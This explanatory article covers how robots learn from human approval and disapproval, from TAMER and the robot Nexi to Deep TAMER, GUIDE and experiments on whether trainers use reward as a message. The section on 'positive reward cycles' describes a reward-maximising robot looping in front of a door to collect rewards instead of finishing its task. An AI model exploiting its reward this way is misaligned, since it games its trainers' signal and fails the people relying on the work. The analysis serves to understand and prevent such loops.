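# Human reward and punishment in robot training, and whether to reward the intention or the outcome

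## What can a trainer's reward be a reward for?

A person can train a robot by watching it and signalling approval or disapproval as it acts, for example with a button press, a mouse click or a spoken word. The robot receives each signal as a positive or negative number, which researchers call human reward. They call the person who gives it the trainer. The term includes punishment because a reward in artificial intelligence can be negative, as Knox and Stone note in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). The method is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and comes to prefer the actions that earn more. Its main attraction is that the trainer does not need to know how to program.

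Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of coffee from a kitchen counter to a table, while a person holds a remote control with two buttons, "good" (+1) and "bad" (−1). The coffee ends up on the floor, and the person presses "bad". The robot may have picked the wrong place to let go of the cup. It may have picked the right place but its gripper slipped, or it may have done everything well but a child ran into the table. The robot receives −1 in every case, and what it learns depends on what its algorithm applies the −1 to.

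### The terms of reinforcement learning

A state, *s*, is the robot's situation as its sensors and software represent it, such as how far away the table is and how level the cup is. An action, *a*, is something the robot can select in that state, such as rolling forward or lowering the arm. The robot's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) describes a policy as a mapping from perceived state to behaviour. If the policy involves chance, π(*s*, *a*) is the probability of choosing *a* in *s*. The reward, *r*, is the number the robot receives for an action, and a reward function, *R*(*s*, *a*), gives the reward for each pair of state and action.

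Rewards add up over time. The return, *G*, is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. How much less depends on the discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1:

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Suppose the job takes three steps (roll to the table, extend the arm, lower the cup) and the person presses "good" once, at the end. With γ = 0.9, the return from the first step is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. With γ = 0.5, it is 0.25. With γ = 0, it is 0, so the final press does not help the robot learn to roll to the table.

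The robot can't be sure that the cup won't spill, so it works with averages. The value of a state, *V*(*s*), is the expected return from *s* if the robot follows its policy. The action-value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the expected return if it takes *a* first and then follows the policy. If lowering the cup succeeds four times in five, and the person presses "good" for a success and "bad" for a spill, the last step is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The first step is then worth 0.81 × 0.6, or about 0.49. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) gives the general formulas, which also include a transition function, the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to the next state *s′*.

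The *a* in *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the action that the robot's controller selected. If the gripper slips, the slip is part of the transition, along with the child and the table, and not part of *a*.

The trainer sees none of these symbols. Knox and Stone therefore distinguish two objectives. The task objective is what the trainer wants done, and the robot has no direct access to it. The learning objective is what the designer built the robot to pursue, such as the largest possible sum of future human reward. A robot can do very well on its learning objective and still fail at the task, for example by leaving the coffee on the counter.

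### Programmed rewards, demonstrations and corrections

In most reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function before training starts. For the cup, it might give +1 whenever a camera detects the cup upright on the table and −1 whenever it detects liquid on the floor. This code applies the same standard every time, but someone has to define the reward fully in advance, and *Learning Something from Nothing* says this may not come naturally to people without technical training. A live trainer can react to a spill that no programmer foresaw, but may also react late, inconsistently or not at all.

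In a demonstration, the person shows the robot the behaviour itself, by guiding its arm to the table or by carrying the cup while it watches. The person must therefore be able to do the task, and in many systems must do it with the robot's limbs and controls. Broekens, in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, distinguishes two ways of using a demonstration. The robot can copy the movements, or it can treat them as an example of how to reach the goal and imitate the intention behind them. The distinction between intention and movement therefore applies to demonstrations too, but here the robot has to work out the human's intention.

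A correction is something between a grade and a demonstration. Najar and Chetouani distinguish evaluative feedback, which grades an action, from corrective feedback, which implies that the action was wrong and indicates the right one. For example, pushing a robot's wrist level shows it how it should have held a cup, which pressing "bad" would not do. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes earlier methods that treat such a push as evidence of the person's implicit reward function, meaning the standard by which the person judges the motion. The paper adds the option of moving objects in the scene instead of the robot.

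Current projects mix these signals. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reviewed 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 of real people training robots. They found ratings, choices between alternatives, corrections and demonstrations, sometimes in combination. (They count a plain negative signal as a correction, which Najar and Chetouani do not.) In several of the studies, engineers had pre-trained the robot before anyone gave it feedback. In their own virtual-reality experiment, people judged how a robot moved around them. Feedback that people volunteered was a better measure of how safe they felt than feedback the system asked for. The person with the remote control also volunteers feedback, since they can press at any moment, but the press alone doesn't show what prompted it.

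### Intention, movement and outcome

The robot's intention is the action or goal that its controller has selected, and the term does not imply that the robot is conscious. *Reinforcement-Driven Shaping of Sequence Learning* defines the term precisely for a controller that builds long tasks from elementary behaviours. Each behaviour has an "intention", which is a stable state of the controller that lasts as long as the behaviour does, and a "condition of satisfaction", which is the result that the robot's sensors should register. In the cup example, the intention might be "put the cup on the table" and the condition of satisfaction a camera image of the cup standing there. An engineer can use the two to check whether the robot did what it intended, regardless of whether anyone wanted it done.

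The movement, which is what the robot's body does, can differ from the intention even when nothing breaks. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal worked with a wheeled humanoid called Nexi, which chose at intervals to turn, move forward or stay still. When Nexi changed action, the visible motion lagged behind the choice. A trainer who pressed a button during the lag was judging the old movement after the robot had already started on the new action, so the reward could go to the wrong one. The researchers made each action last long enough (2.5 seconds for a turn, 1.5 for the others) for the trainer to see it and respond.

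The outcome is the resulting state of the world, such as coffee in the cup or on the floor. It includes the effects of clumsiness and luck.

A trainer's reward can thus be intention-based, action-based or outcome-based, depending on which of these the trainer presses in response to. The table shows the four combinations of intention and outcome for the cup, where a "good" intention is one the trainer would approve of.

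| | Good outcome: the cup stands on the table, full | Bad outcome: the coffee is on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| **Good intention:** the controller selects "set the cup down on the table" | The robot sets the cup down as planned. Intention +1, movement +1, outcome +1 | The gripper slips (movement −1), or a child knocks the table after a clean landing (movement +1). Intention +1, outcome −1 |
| **Bad intention:** the controller selects "let go" short of the table | The gripper jams and the cup rides on to the table (movement +1), or it opens and a bystander catches the cup and puts it down (movement −1). Intention −1, outcome +1 | The robot lets go and the cup falls. Intention −1, movement −1, outcome −1 |

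When the intention and the outcome are both good or both bad, the trainer presses the same button whichever one the reward is for, so nobody could tell which it was from a record of the presses. The two kinds of reward differ only when one is good and the other is bad. In those cases, a reward for the action matches a reward for the outcome if the body failed to carry out the selected action, and matches a reward for the intention if the body carried it out but something in the world interfered.

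This result assumes that the trainer has no separate standard for the movement, but some trainers have one. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, taught novices to score the moves of a small robot arm with a slider. The correct score was lower the farther the arm was from its target and the larger the move, because large moves are rough and can damage the robot. In one exercise, the largest move took the arm all the way to the target and earned −100, the lowest score available. Similarly, if a robot flung its arm across the kitchen and set the cup down without spilling, its intention and the outcome would both be good, but a careful owner might well punish the movement.

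The same scoring rule shows why a reward is not the same as a value. The score does not depend on the direction of the move, so a move towards the target and an equally large move away from it get the same immediate score. One step later, an arm that moved away is further from the target and scores worse. A learner with γ = 0 would ignore that later loss.

### Before the act, after the act, and what the trainer means

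A trainer can reward an intention at two moments, one of which is before the act. Suppose a robot holding a cup announces that it is about to let go, and the person presses "bad" before it does. The movement has no outcome yet, so the press can only concern the plan, though the person presumably judges the plan by where it would lead. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2012) describes a similar design, in which the robot speaks the name of its next planned action.

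The other moment to reward an intention is after an act that turned out differently from the plan. For example, the coffee ends up on the floor, but the trainer believes the robot was trying to set the cup down properly and presses "good". This is harder for the trainer, who must disregard the visible mess and use the robot's movements or some display of its plans to work out what it had selected.

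In both cases the intention in question is the robot's, which is separate from what the trainer intends by the press. Someone who presses "good" when the robot is halfway across the kitchen may be approving of the last metre, or may mean "keep going". Broekens observes that people give learning robots pure feedback on past behaviour, anticipatory feedback, signals meant to direct the robot's attention, and mixtures of these, and concludes that an algorithm cannot simply equate human feedback with reward. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had already tested experimentally whether the two can be equated, because several earlier systems gave a person control of the reward signal and assumed that the person would use it in the way the algorithm was designed for.

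What a trainer reacts to can vary independently of what the trainer means by pressing a button. A person reacting to spilled coffee is responding to an outcome, but may mean "that was the wrong thing to do" or only "be careful next time". Silence is also ambiguous, since a trainer may press neither button out of mild approval, mild disapproval or inattention.

### From animal shaping to robots

Teaching by reward is much older than robotics. In 1898 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described animal learning as trial, error and accidental success. In B. F. Skinner's technique of shaping, the trainer rewards behaviour that comes a little closer to the target each time, instead of waiting for the animal to succeed by accident. Rosales-Ruiz (2007) draws this contrast in *Teaching Dogs the Clicker Way*, an article on clicker training, the best-known modern form of shaping. In 1950 Alan Turing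 suggested that people might teach a machine much as they teach a child.

Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti brought Skinner's term "shaping" into robotics in the 1990s. Dorigo (1995), in *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse*, reported that a small mobile robot learned to approach a light, even with noisy or damaged parts. Its trainer was a computer program that responded continually to the robot's latest action. Shalizi, in *Crawling Towards the Light*, a review of the pair's 1998 book, writes that this program "alternately whacks the robot and tosses it a biscuit". Shalizi would have preferred a program that judged only whether the behaviour as a whole came out right, but recognised that someone would then have to work out which of many earlier decisions deserved the reward, a problem known as credit assignment. Urzelai, Floreano and colleagues, in *Incremental Robot Shaping*, give a warning that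 applies equally to human trainers. A trained robot may misbehave either because it failed to learn what it was taught or because it learned correctly and the teaching was wrong.

People gradually replaced programs as the source of reward. In 1999, the museum guide robot MINERVA learned from the number of visitors around it, an outcome-based reward that nobody gave on purpose. Live users deliberately rewarded software before they rewarded robots. Isbell and colleagues used such reward in a text-based online community in 2006, Thomaz and Breazeal in a simulated kitchen in 2008, and Knox and Stone in Tetris in 2009.

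The researchers who trained the robot Nexi counted only two earlier projects that had trained a physical robot with live human reward. In one, the robot also learned from demonstrations, simulation and a programmed reward. In the other, one of the study's authors gave reward by a fixed rule. Nexi was the first robot to learn from free-form human reward alone. It used TAMER, a method that learns to predict the trainer's reward for each action. Nexi learned five behaviours with the same algorithm, including approaching an object, turning away from it and stopping at a conversational distance. Its only trainer was Knox, who had helped invent TAMER.

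## How does a robot learn from approval and disapproval?

TAMER, the method used to train Nexi, is short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone (2008) introduced it in *TAMER* with a program that played Tetris. The program made the move it predicted would earn the most reward from the trainer, rather than calculating which moves would clear the most lines.

### The three steps of TAMER

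A robot that runs TAMER repeats three steps:

1. Credit assignment: when the trainer presses a button, the program estimates which recent state and action the press refers to.
2. Regression, which means learning to predict a number from examples: the program uses the press to adjust a model, *R_H*(*s*, *a*), that predicts the human reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.
3. Action selection: the robot takes the action with the highest predicted reward in its current state.

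Suppose the robot with the coffee has stopped just short of the table. Its model predicts a reward of 0.3 for letting go of the cup and 0.1 for rolling forward, so it lets go, and the trainer presses "bad". The reward is −1 and the prediction was 0.3, so the error is −1.3. The program adjusts the prediction by only a fraction of the error, which limits the damage from a mistaken press. If the fraction is 0.2, the prediction for letting go drops by 0.26, to 0.04. Rolling forward now has the higher predicted reward, so the robot will roll forward the next time it stops here.

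This is also why TAMER usually doesn't need to try actions at random. Most reinforcement learners have to do so now and then, or they might never discover a better action. A TAMER trainer can instead punish an action until the robot switches to another. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, found that this was enough in both tasks they tested, but they note that it may not be if there are actions the trainer doesn't know about or can't judge.

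If the trainer presses nothing, the model doesn't change. Knox and Stone chose this rule because a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention, or may have left because the robot was already good enough. The robot can carry on without the trainer because it still has the model. It can also act in situations the trainer never judged. The model predicts from features of the state, such as the distance to the table, so a press in one position changes the predictions for similar positions.

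### The trainer's press as a full verdict

TAMER is a myopic learner, meaning its discount factor is 0. Knox and Stone justify this by assuming that the trainer has already thought about the future. Suppose a chair stands between the robot and the table, and the robot backs away to go round it. A programmed reward for being close to the table would penalise this move. A person who sees where the robot is heading can press "good" at once, taking into account the move's later benefits as well as the move itself. If every press takes later benefits into account, the robot doesn't need to add up future rewards.

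Trainers may not always judge this way. Someone who doesn't see the point of the detour will press "bad", and TAMER has no later reward to correct the mistake. Knox and Stone left for future work tasks in which the trainer sometimes can't see the behaviour and tasks in which its results come late. The approach also makes more work for the trainer. The person with the remote control can't simply reward the robot for reaching the table, and has to show it which way to turn at each corner. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, say that the trainer has to "micromanage" the robot, although they found short-sighted algorithms much easier to design for human reward.

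The early results fit this account of quick learning under close supervision. In the 2009 study, nine people trained Tetris programs, which cleared about 66 lines on average by the third game. Programs that learned from the game's own score cleared five lines or fewer at that stage. The best of them eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but only after thousands of games. The study also offers some evidence about lay trainers. Nineteen people trained a simulated car to climb a hill, and the four without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

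### Which action does a press refer to?

A trainer needs time to see what the robot did, judge it and press a button. In Tetris, each move lasted more than a second, so trainers could respond to individual moves. The simulated car chose a new action about every 0.15 seconds, so several actions had gone by before a trainer could react.

TAMER deals with this by estimating how likely each delay is. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability density of a delay of *x* seconds. If an action began *t*₂ seconds before the press and ended *t*₁ seconds before it, the action's credit is the probability that the delay lies between those two times:

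credit = ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*, from *t*₁ to *t*₂

Knox and Stone set *f* to zero below 0.2 seconds, because people can't respond faster than that. For Nexi, Knox and colleagues treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds as equally likely. An action's credit is then the fraction of that 0.6-second window that it occupied.

Suppose the trainer presses "good", worth +1, at 10.0 seconds, and the press refers to something that happened between 9.2 and 9.8 seconds. The robot's actions share the credit in proportion to how much of that time each one occupied. If the robot switched from rolling forward to lowering its arm at 9.7 seconds, rolling occupied 0.5 of the 0.6 seconds, so it gets about 0.83 and lowering the arm gets about 0.17. If the robot switched at 9.9 seconds, rolling gets all the credit, even though the arm is already moving when the trainer presses. When several presses refer to the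 same action, its shares add up.

An even split is a compromise, because if the trainer meant only the rolling, half of the reward goes to the wrong action. How often the reward is split depends on how long actions last. If the robot changes its action every 1.5 seconds and the trainer presses at random moments, the window will contain a change 40% of the time (0.6 divided by 1.5). If actions last 0.15 seconds, the window will always contain a change.

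The window also means that rewarding or punishing an outcome works only if the outcome follows the action almost immediately. Suppose the robot lets go of the cup too near the edge of the table and starts to roll away. The cup wobbles for two seconds and falls, and the trainer presses "bad" half a second later. The window covers the moment of the fall, when the robot was rolling away, so TAMER lowers the prediction for rolling away and leaves the bad release unpunished.

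Feedback on an outcome can mislead the robot even when it is immediate. TAMER applies each press to the action that the controller selected, whatever the trainer was reacting to. If the gripper slips while the robot is setting the cup down in the right place, the trainer may immediately punish the spill. The model has no separate entry for slips, so it lowers the predicted reward for "set the cup down", and the robot becomes less likely to choose that action even though it was correct.

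### Training Nexi

On Nexi, the model covered four actions (left turns, right turns, moving forward and staying still) and two features of the state, the robot's distance and angle to an object that the trainer could move around. Motion-capture cameras supplied both features. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1. A third button switched learning on and off, so that the trainer could watch what Nexi had learned. A fourth stopped the robot to prevent collisions.

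Nexi's reward model used *k*-nearest neighbours. To predict the reward for turning left, it found past left turns in the most similar positions and averaged the rewards they had earned. The number of turns it averaged was the square root of the number on record, rounded down, so with 30 left turns on record it used the closest five. As the record grew, each mistaken press mattered less. The model also scaled down rewards from less similar positions, which pulled its predictions towards zero. The researchers wanted this because a few harsh punishments early on might otherwise have stopped Nexi from ever trying an action again.

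When two actions had the same predicted reward, Nexi repeated its previous action. It therefore changed actions less often, so there were fewer presses that could refer to either of two actions.

Knox taught each of the five behaviours from scratch, changing only the presses and the way the object moved.

| Behaviour | What Nexi had to do | Minutes with learning switched on | Minutes in the whole session |
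|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Face the object, drive up to it and stop just in front | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Drive towards the object and stop about 60 cm away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object, without moving forward | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is close in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move away from an object behind its back, as if the object repelled it | 7.3 | 16.4 |

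These times do not show which behaviours are hard to teach. "Go to" took by far the longest, but Knox taught it first. Knox taught the other four with half a day's more practice and a better training strategy, after the researchers had fixed a fault in the set-up.

Knox did all the training, so the study does not show how long anyone else would need. MIT Media Lab's *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement*, a project page about the same work, describes a system for "ordinary, non-technical users", but the study did not test any. The lay trainers in 2009 worked with simulations, which rarely have the problems that spoiled Nexi's early sessions.

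### When the trainer and the robot disagree about what happened

Nearly all of the sessions with Nexi that failed did so because the trainer rewarded what appeared to be happening, while the robot's software had recorded something else.

One problem was that Nexi's visible movements lagged behind its choices. Suppose Nexi switches from turning to staying still, but its body keeps turning for another half a second. The trainer sees it turning 0.3 seconds after the switch and presses "bad" 0.5 seconds later. Nexi applies that press to the actions it chose between 0 and 0.6 seconds after the switch, so it assigns the whole punishment for the turn to "stay still". The researchers therefore made every action last at least 1.5 seconds. Nexi moved at 7.5 centimetres per second, so a single step forward covered about 11 centimetres at most.

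The other, most common cause was that Nexi lost track of the object. When the trainer carried the object out of the cameras' range, the software kept using its last known position. If the trainer moved the object from Nexi's left to its right and then rewarded a right turn, the model would learn to turn right when the object was on the left. The trainer had no way to notice this, so the researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object. Knox then taught the remaining four behaviours in four consecutive sessions.

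In these sessions, the robot could learn the wrong thing even if the trainer judged correctly and the algorithm worked as designed. One response is to show people only what the robot can sense. Knox and colleagues point to an experiment by Crick and colleagues in which people steered a robot using either a video feed or a display limited to the robot's perceptions. The people with the limited display steered worse, but the robot learned more from their demonstrations.

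### Deep networks and trainers who wait for the result

Nexi's model handled two numbers, whereas a camera image contains thousands. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the simple reward model with a deep neural network, so that a trainer could teach a program whose only input was the screen of the Atari game Bowling. Each state consisted of two images, or 51,200 numbers. Before people began training the program, the researchers taught part of the network to compress these to 100 numbers. The program also stored every feedback signal and learned from it repeatedly, because a trainer gives only about a thousand signals in 15 minutes.

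Deep TAMER uses credit differently from the version on Nexi. It does not divide a reward of +1 into shares. For each recent action it tries to reduce the quantity

credit × (*R_H*(*s*, *a*) − *h*)²

where *h* is the trainer's full reward. The predictions for both actions in an even split therefore move towards +1, but each press has less influence on them than it would have on a single action that received all the credit.

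Nine people each trained a program for 15 minutes, and six of the programs ended up playing better than their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images. Newer methods have since beaten these scores. The researchers also compared two assumptions about how long trainers take to respond. One put nearly all the probability on delays of under two seconds, and the other treated every delay from about 0.2 to 4 seconds as equally likely. The program learned better with the wider assumption, probably because the trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen. Their presses came two to four seconds after the throw, and delays of that length get about 1% of the probability under the narrow assumption and just over half under the wide one.

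So these trainers were rewarding outcomes, although TAMER's designers had expected trainers to judge actions. A wider window let the program learn from such rewards, but less precisely, because the program also gave the same credit to everything else that happened in those four seconds.

Later research has treated this kind of waiting as a separate problem from reaction time. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studied people who supervise a simulated car and take the controls when it goes wrong. Taking over is a correction, not a reward, but the delay has a similar effect. Supervisors were sometimes late because they were distracted, and sometimes because they saw a small mistake and waited to see whether the car would recover. If someone takes over just before the car hits a tree, the car learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on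 the road. Late takeovers taught the car less than prompt ones. The paper's method compares stretches of driving that led to a takeover with stretches that did not, and uses many such comparisons to learn which actions tend to cause trouble. This reduced crashes, but it requires supervisors to report roughly how late they were.

The timing of a person's response can also be informative. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treats the timing of a correction as evidence of what the person wants, rather than only as a delay to subtract. The virtual-reality experiment by Coroiu and colleagues also suggests that timing matters. People prompted to judge how much distance a robot kept gave about nine verdicts each, 93% of them positive, while people who chose when to respond gave about five, 78% of them positive. The prompts appeared just as the robot had finished a delivery,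 and the researchers suspect that this timing encouraged positive answers. If so, a good outcome improved people's opinion of the movement that led to it.

No single time window has proved best. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), which adds human feedback to learning from demonstrations, compared windows of 0.3, 0.6 and 1 second. Success rates were 69%, 71% and 76%, but they varied so much between runs that the differences may be due to chance.

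### Continuous scores and comparisons

A button press carries little information. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) asked trainers to hover a mouse over a scale instead, so that the program received a score at every step. This makes credit assignment much simpler, because the program can shift the whole stream of scores back by a fixed delay. After trying the games themselves, the researchers chose delays of two seconds for bowling and one second for two maze games, in which the program had to find a treasure or catch an opponent.

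GUIDE also takes future rewards into account, which TAMER does not. It adds the trainer's score to the game's own reward and maximises the sum over time, with a discount factor of 0.99. A second network learns to predict the trainer's scores, much as *R_H* does, and provides the scores once the trainer leaves after ten minutes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the idea that human feedback is not an ordinary reward as the field's central theoretical insight, yet GUIDE does well while treating feedback as an ordinary reward.

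Fifty people without special training took part. In the maze games, the programs they trained succeeded up to 30% more often than programs that learned from the game's reward alone. They also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. That gap does not show how much the continuous scores contributed, because GUIDE also learned from the game's reward, while Deep TAMER learned only from the trainer. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

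Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used the same 50 people's scores in a different way. They found that a trainer often gives very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times in a session, so they stopped treating a score as an absolute number. Their program takes ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds, and turns them into 45 comparisons: the behaviour at this moment was better than, worse than or about as good as the behaviour at that one. It then fits a reward model to the comparisons. If the model gives two pieces of behaviour the values *r*_A and *r*_B, the probability that the trainer prefers A is

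*P*(A over B) = e^(*r*_A) / (e^(*r*_A) + e^(*r*_B))

For example, values of 0.8 and 0.3 give a probability of 62%. Only the difference between the values matters, so a trainer who becomes stricter over ten minutes does little harm, as long as the standard is steady within each five-second period.

On its own, this method beat GUIDE in all three games with the 15 trainers who had done best on a set of cognitive tests, but with all 50 trainers it fell slightly behind in the treasure game. Ji and Chen then let the 50 reward models vote on each comparison. Programs that learned from the votes did best in every game, and in both maze games they outperformed programs that learned from a detailed reward function written by experts. The trainers' scores thus contained more usable information than the earlier method had extracted. All the tests were run in simulation, without the problems of lagging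 wheels or lost objects.

Other researchers ask the trainer for a different kind of feedback. In *CueLearner* (2025), the trainer picks from a few options for how an action should have been different. This is about as easy as pressing "good" or "bad", and it also shows the robot which way to improve.

### What people do with physical robots now

*Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of how people teach robots to handle objects, presents TAMER as an early example of learning from evaluations and reports promising results from combining evaluations with corrections. Large trials with people are still rare. Of the 20 studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, some of which used simulations, half were pilots with fewer than 25 participants.

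In recent systems, people who train robot arms seldom comment on each movement. *USER* (2026), a system for training physical robots as they work, uses human reward for tasks such as tightening a cap, but the reward is sparse, meaning most steps receive none. The robot also starts with 20 demonstrations of that task. For inserting a peg into a hole, a learned reward model worked about as well as rewards from a person, so predicting the trainer's judgement is still useful even where trainers no longer press buttons constantly.

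In *Training in Deployment* (2026), a person watches a two-armed robot, takes over when necessary, and confirms at the end whether the attempt succeeded. Only successful attempts go into the training data. The data for one task, inserting a bit, consisted of 41 attempts totalling 21.6 minutes of movement, and the person was in control for less than 4% of that time. Each approval covered an average of about 32 seconds of behaviour, compared with a window of 0.6 seconds for each press on Nexi's remote.

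## Is a trainer's reward something to maximise or a message to interpret?

Once a robot has matched a press to an action, it can treat the +1 as something to collect, and look for the behaviour that collects the most. Or it can treat the +1 as evidence that the action was right, and look for the behaviour the trainer has in mind. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a two-year-old whose parents give him candy for using the toilet. He might conclude that using the toilet is correct, or that it is a good way to get candy.

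Both conclusions often lead to the same behaviour, but not when there is a way to get the candy without doing what the parents wanted. Experiments show that most trainers leave such a way open.

### Two learners, one set of presses

Ho and colleagues describe each reading as a type of learner. A reward-maximising learner treats the trainer's feedback, *f*, a number from −1 to +1, as its reward. It calculates the action-value *Q*(*s*, *a*) assuming it will act as well as possible afterwards, and takes the action with the highest value.

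An action-signalling learner instead estimates the target policy, *T*, which is the behaviour the trainer wants to teach. It starts with a probability for each policy the trainer might want and updates these probabilities after every press, using Bayes' rule:

P(*T* | feedback so far) ∝ P(*T*) × P(*f*₁ | *s*₁, *a*₁, *T*) × P(*f*₂ | *s*₂, *a*₂, *T*) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(*T*) is the probability of *T* before any feedback. Each of the other terms is the probability that a trainer who wanted *T* would give that feedback to that action in that state. The learner then takes the action most likely to be right, which it finds by adding up the probabilities of all the policies that include each action.

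Interpreting feedback as a message requires an assumption about how trainers respond. In an earlier thesis, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, Ho assumed that trainers never punish a correct action or reward a wrong one, so a single mistaken press could rule out the correct policy. The 2019 version allows for mistakes by setting the likelihood of feedback *f* to 1/(1 + e^(−2*f*)) if the action was correct and 1/(1 + e^(2*f*)) if it was wrong.

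Suppose the robot with the coffee reaches a junction where either direction is equally likely to be correct. It turns left and the trainer presses "good" (+1). The likelihoods are 0.88 and 0.12, so the probability that left is correct rises from 50% to 88%. A second "good" for the same turn raises it to 98%, and further presses add almost nothing. If the trainer doesn't press, *f* is 0, both likelihoods are 0.5 and the probability stays the same. For a reward-maximising learner, by contrast, the tenth +1 adds as much reward as the first.

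A designer can also change the assumption to allow for accidents. Suppose the gripper slips while the robot is setting the cup down in the right place, and the trainer presses "bad". With the formulas above, the probability that this was the right action would fall from 50% to 12%. If the designer instead assumes that trainers punish 90% of spills that follow a wrong action and 70% of spills that follow a right one, the probability falls only to 44%. Ho and colleagues did not model accidents (in their experiments every move worked as selected), but their equation can include them.

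The two learners behave alike when there is only one choice to make, such as which of several levers to press once. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) notes that they also behave alike when the discount factor is 0. The most valuable action is then the one that earned the most approval.

### Why a robot might never go through a door

Suppose the robot has to carry the coffee along a corridor and through a door, and the task ends when it goes through. It seems sensible for the trainer to give +1 for each step towards the door and nothing for a step back.

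When the robot is one tile from the door, going through is worth 1. If it steps back instead, it gets 0, but then it can step forward again for +1, step back for 0, and so on forever. The value of doing this is

0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + 0 + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

Walking back and forth in front of the door is worth more than going in whenever γ/(1 − γ²) is greater than 1, which happens once γ exceeds about 0.618. With γ = 0.9, the expression equals 0.9 / 0.19, or about 4.74, so a reward-maximising robot keeps walking back and forth and never delivers the coffee.

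The trainer can remove the loop by giving −1 for each step back. Stepping back and forth then earns −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on, for a discounted total of −1/(1 + γ). This is negative for every discount factor, so going through the door is always better.

| Discount factor | Go through the door now | Step back and forth forever | Step back and forth, with −1 for each step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
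| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 0.618 | 1 | 1 | −0.62 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 | −0.53 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.7 | −0.50 |

A smaller punishment can be enough, and with γ = 0.9 anything harsher than −0.71 works. The trainer could also stop rewarding the steps along the corridor and reward only the last one, or give a much bigger reward for going in, though with γ = 0.99 that reward would have to equal about 50 ordinary presses. A time limit doesn't solve the problem, because the robot can loop until just before time runs out and then go in.

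Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle, and they knew about it from programmed rewards in the late 1990s. Ho and colleagues prove that when feedback stays the same over time, a reward-maximising learner will not learn the target policy if a loop that departs from it earns more discounted reward. A net gain alone is not enough to prevent the learner from learning the target policy. With γ = 0.5, the loop at the door has a net gain of 0.67, but going in is still better.

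An action-signalling robot has no reason to loop. It treats +1 for a forward step as evidence that moving forward is right in that place, and it doesn't aim to collect more such evidence.

### How people train virtual dogs and children

Ho and colleagues used this difference to test what people expect of a learner. If trainers think of rewards as incentives, they should avoid positive reward cycles or remove them when a learner exploits them. If they think of rewards as messages, they have no reason to worry about cycles.

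The task is set in a three-by-three garden of tiles. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner and should follow a path up the left side and along the top, into a house in the top right corner. The other four tiles are flower beds. The route takes three intermediate steps and a fourth that ends the task.

In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs make one move apiece, covering every possible move in the garden. After each move they set a slider between a mild electric shock (−1) and a few treats (+1), with scolding, nothing and praise in between. Of the 39 trainers, 36 (92%) created at least one positive reward cycle. Some cycles ran through the flower beds, where a dog would receive punishments as well as rewards. The researchers counted these only if the trainer had separately said that a dog would prefer such a mixture to nothing. For example, 35 of the 39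 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises.

One possible objection is that the slider mixed praise, which is naturally a message, with a biscuit, which is naturally an incentive. The researchers therefore recruited 80 more people and gave half of them a slider with only physical responses (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and the other half one with only verbal responses. Cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people with the physical slider and 35 of the 40 with the verbal one.

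In the second set of experiments, each person trained a single dog over several "game days". The dog followed a script and improved regardless of what the trainer did, though none of the 37 trainers in the first version rated it as completely unresponsive. In that version, the dog performed perfectly on days six and seven, then on day eight walked a six-step loop, up the path and back through the flower beds. Feedback for the loop totalled +0.67 on average, and 24 trainers (65%) gave it a net reward.

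The other version had 41 trainers and seven perfect days before the loop. By then the average total was only +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. Trainers still rewarded the correct intermediate steps, but less than before. This is weaker evidence that trainers use reward as a message, since trainers who were gradually withdrawing an incentive might behave the same way. Another explanation is that trainers expect more from a learner as it improves, an idea behind the later algorithm COACH.

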